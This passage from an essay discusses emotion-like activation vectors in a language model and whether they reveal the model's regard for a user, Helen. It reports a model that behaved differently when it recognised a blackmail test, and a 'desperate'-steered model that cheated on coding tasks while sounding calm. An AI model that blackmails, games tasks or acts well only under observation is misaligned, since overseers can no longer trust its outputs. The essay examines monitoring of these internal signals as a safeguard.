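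None of this shows that a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues describe "functional emotions", patterns of behaviour like those of a person under the influence of an emotion, and stress that these do not imply subjective experience. The Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, considers it debatable whether functional emotions can teach us anything about emotions in biological brains. For Helen, whether the system feels anything matters less than what it does, and the vectors clearly affect what it does.

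The vectors may also help when a system's behaviour or text is misleading. Sofroniew and colleagues had to run the blackmail test on an early version of the model, because the finished one recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. A system that behaves well whenever it suspects a test looks the same from outside as one that cares. The model with "desperate" strengthened also cheated on its programming tasks while sounding composed. Watching the vectors could reveal pressure that the text doesn't show, and the Luo Lab compares this to psychiatric monitoring. But a reading of "desperate" or "loving" does not measure a, the weight a system gives to another's welfare. Helen's app could score high on "loving" while it sold her the imitation of her husband, and these studies did not look for a signal that shows how much her welfare counts when helping her requires the system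 to give something up.
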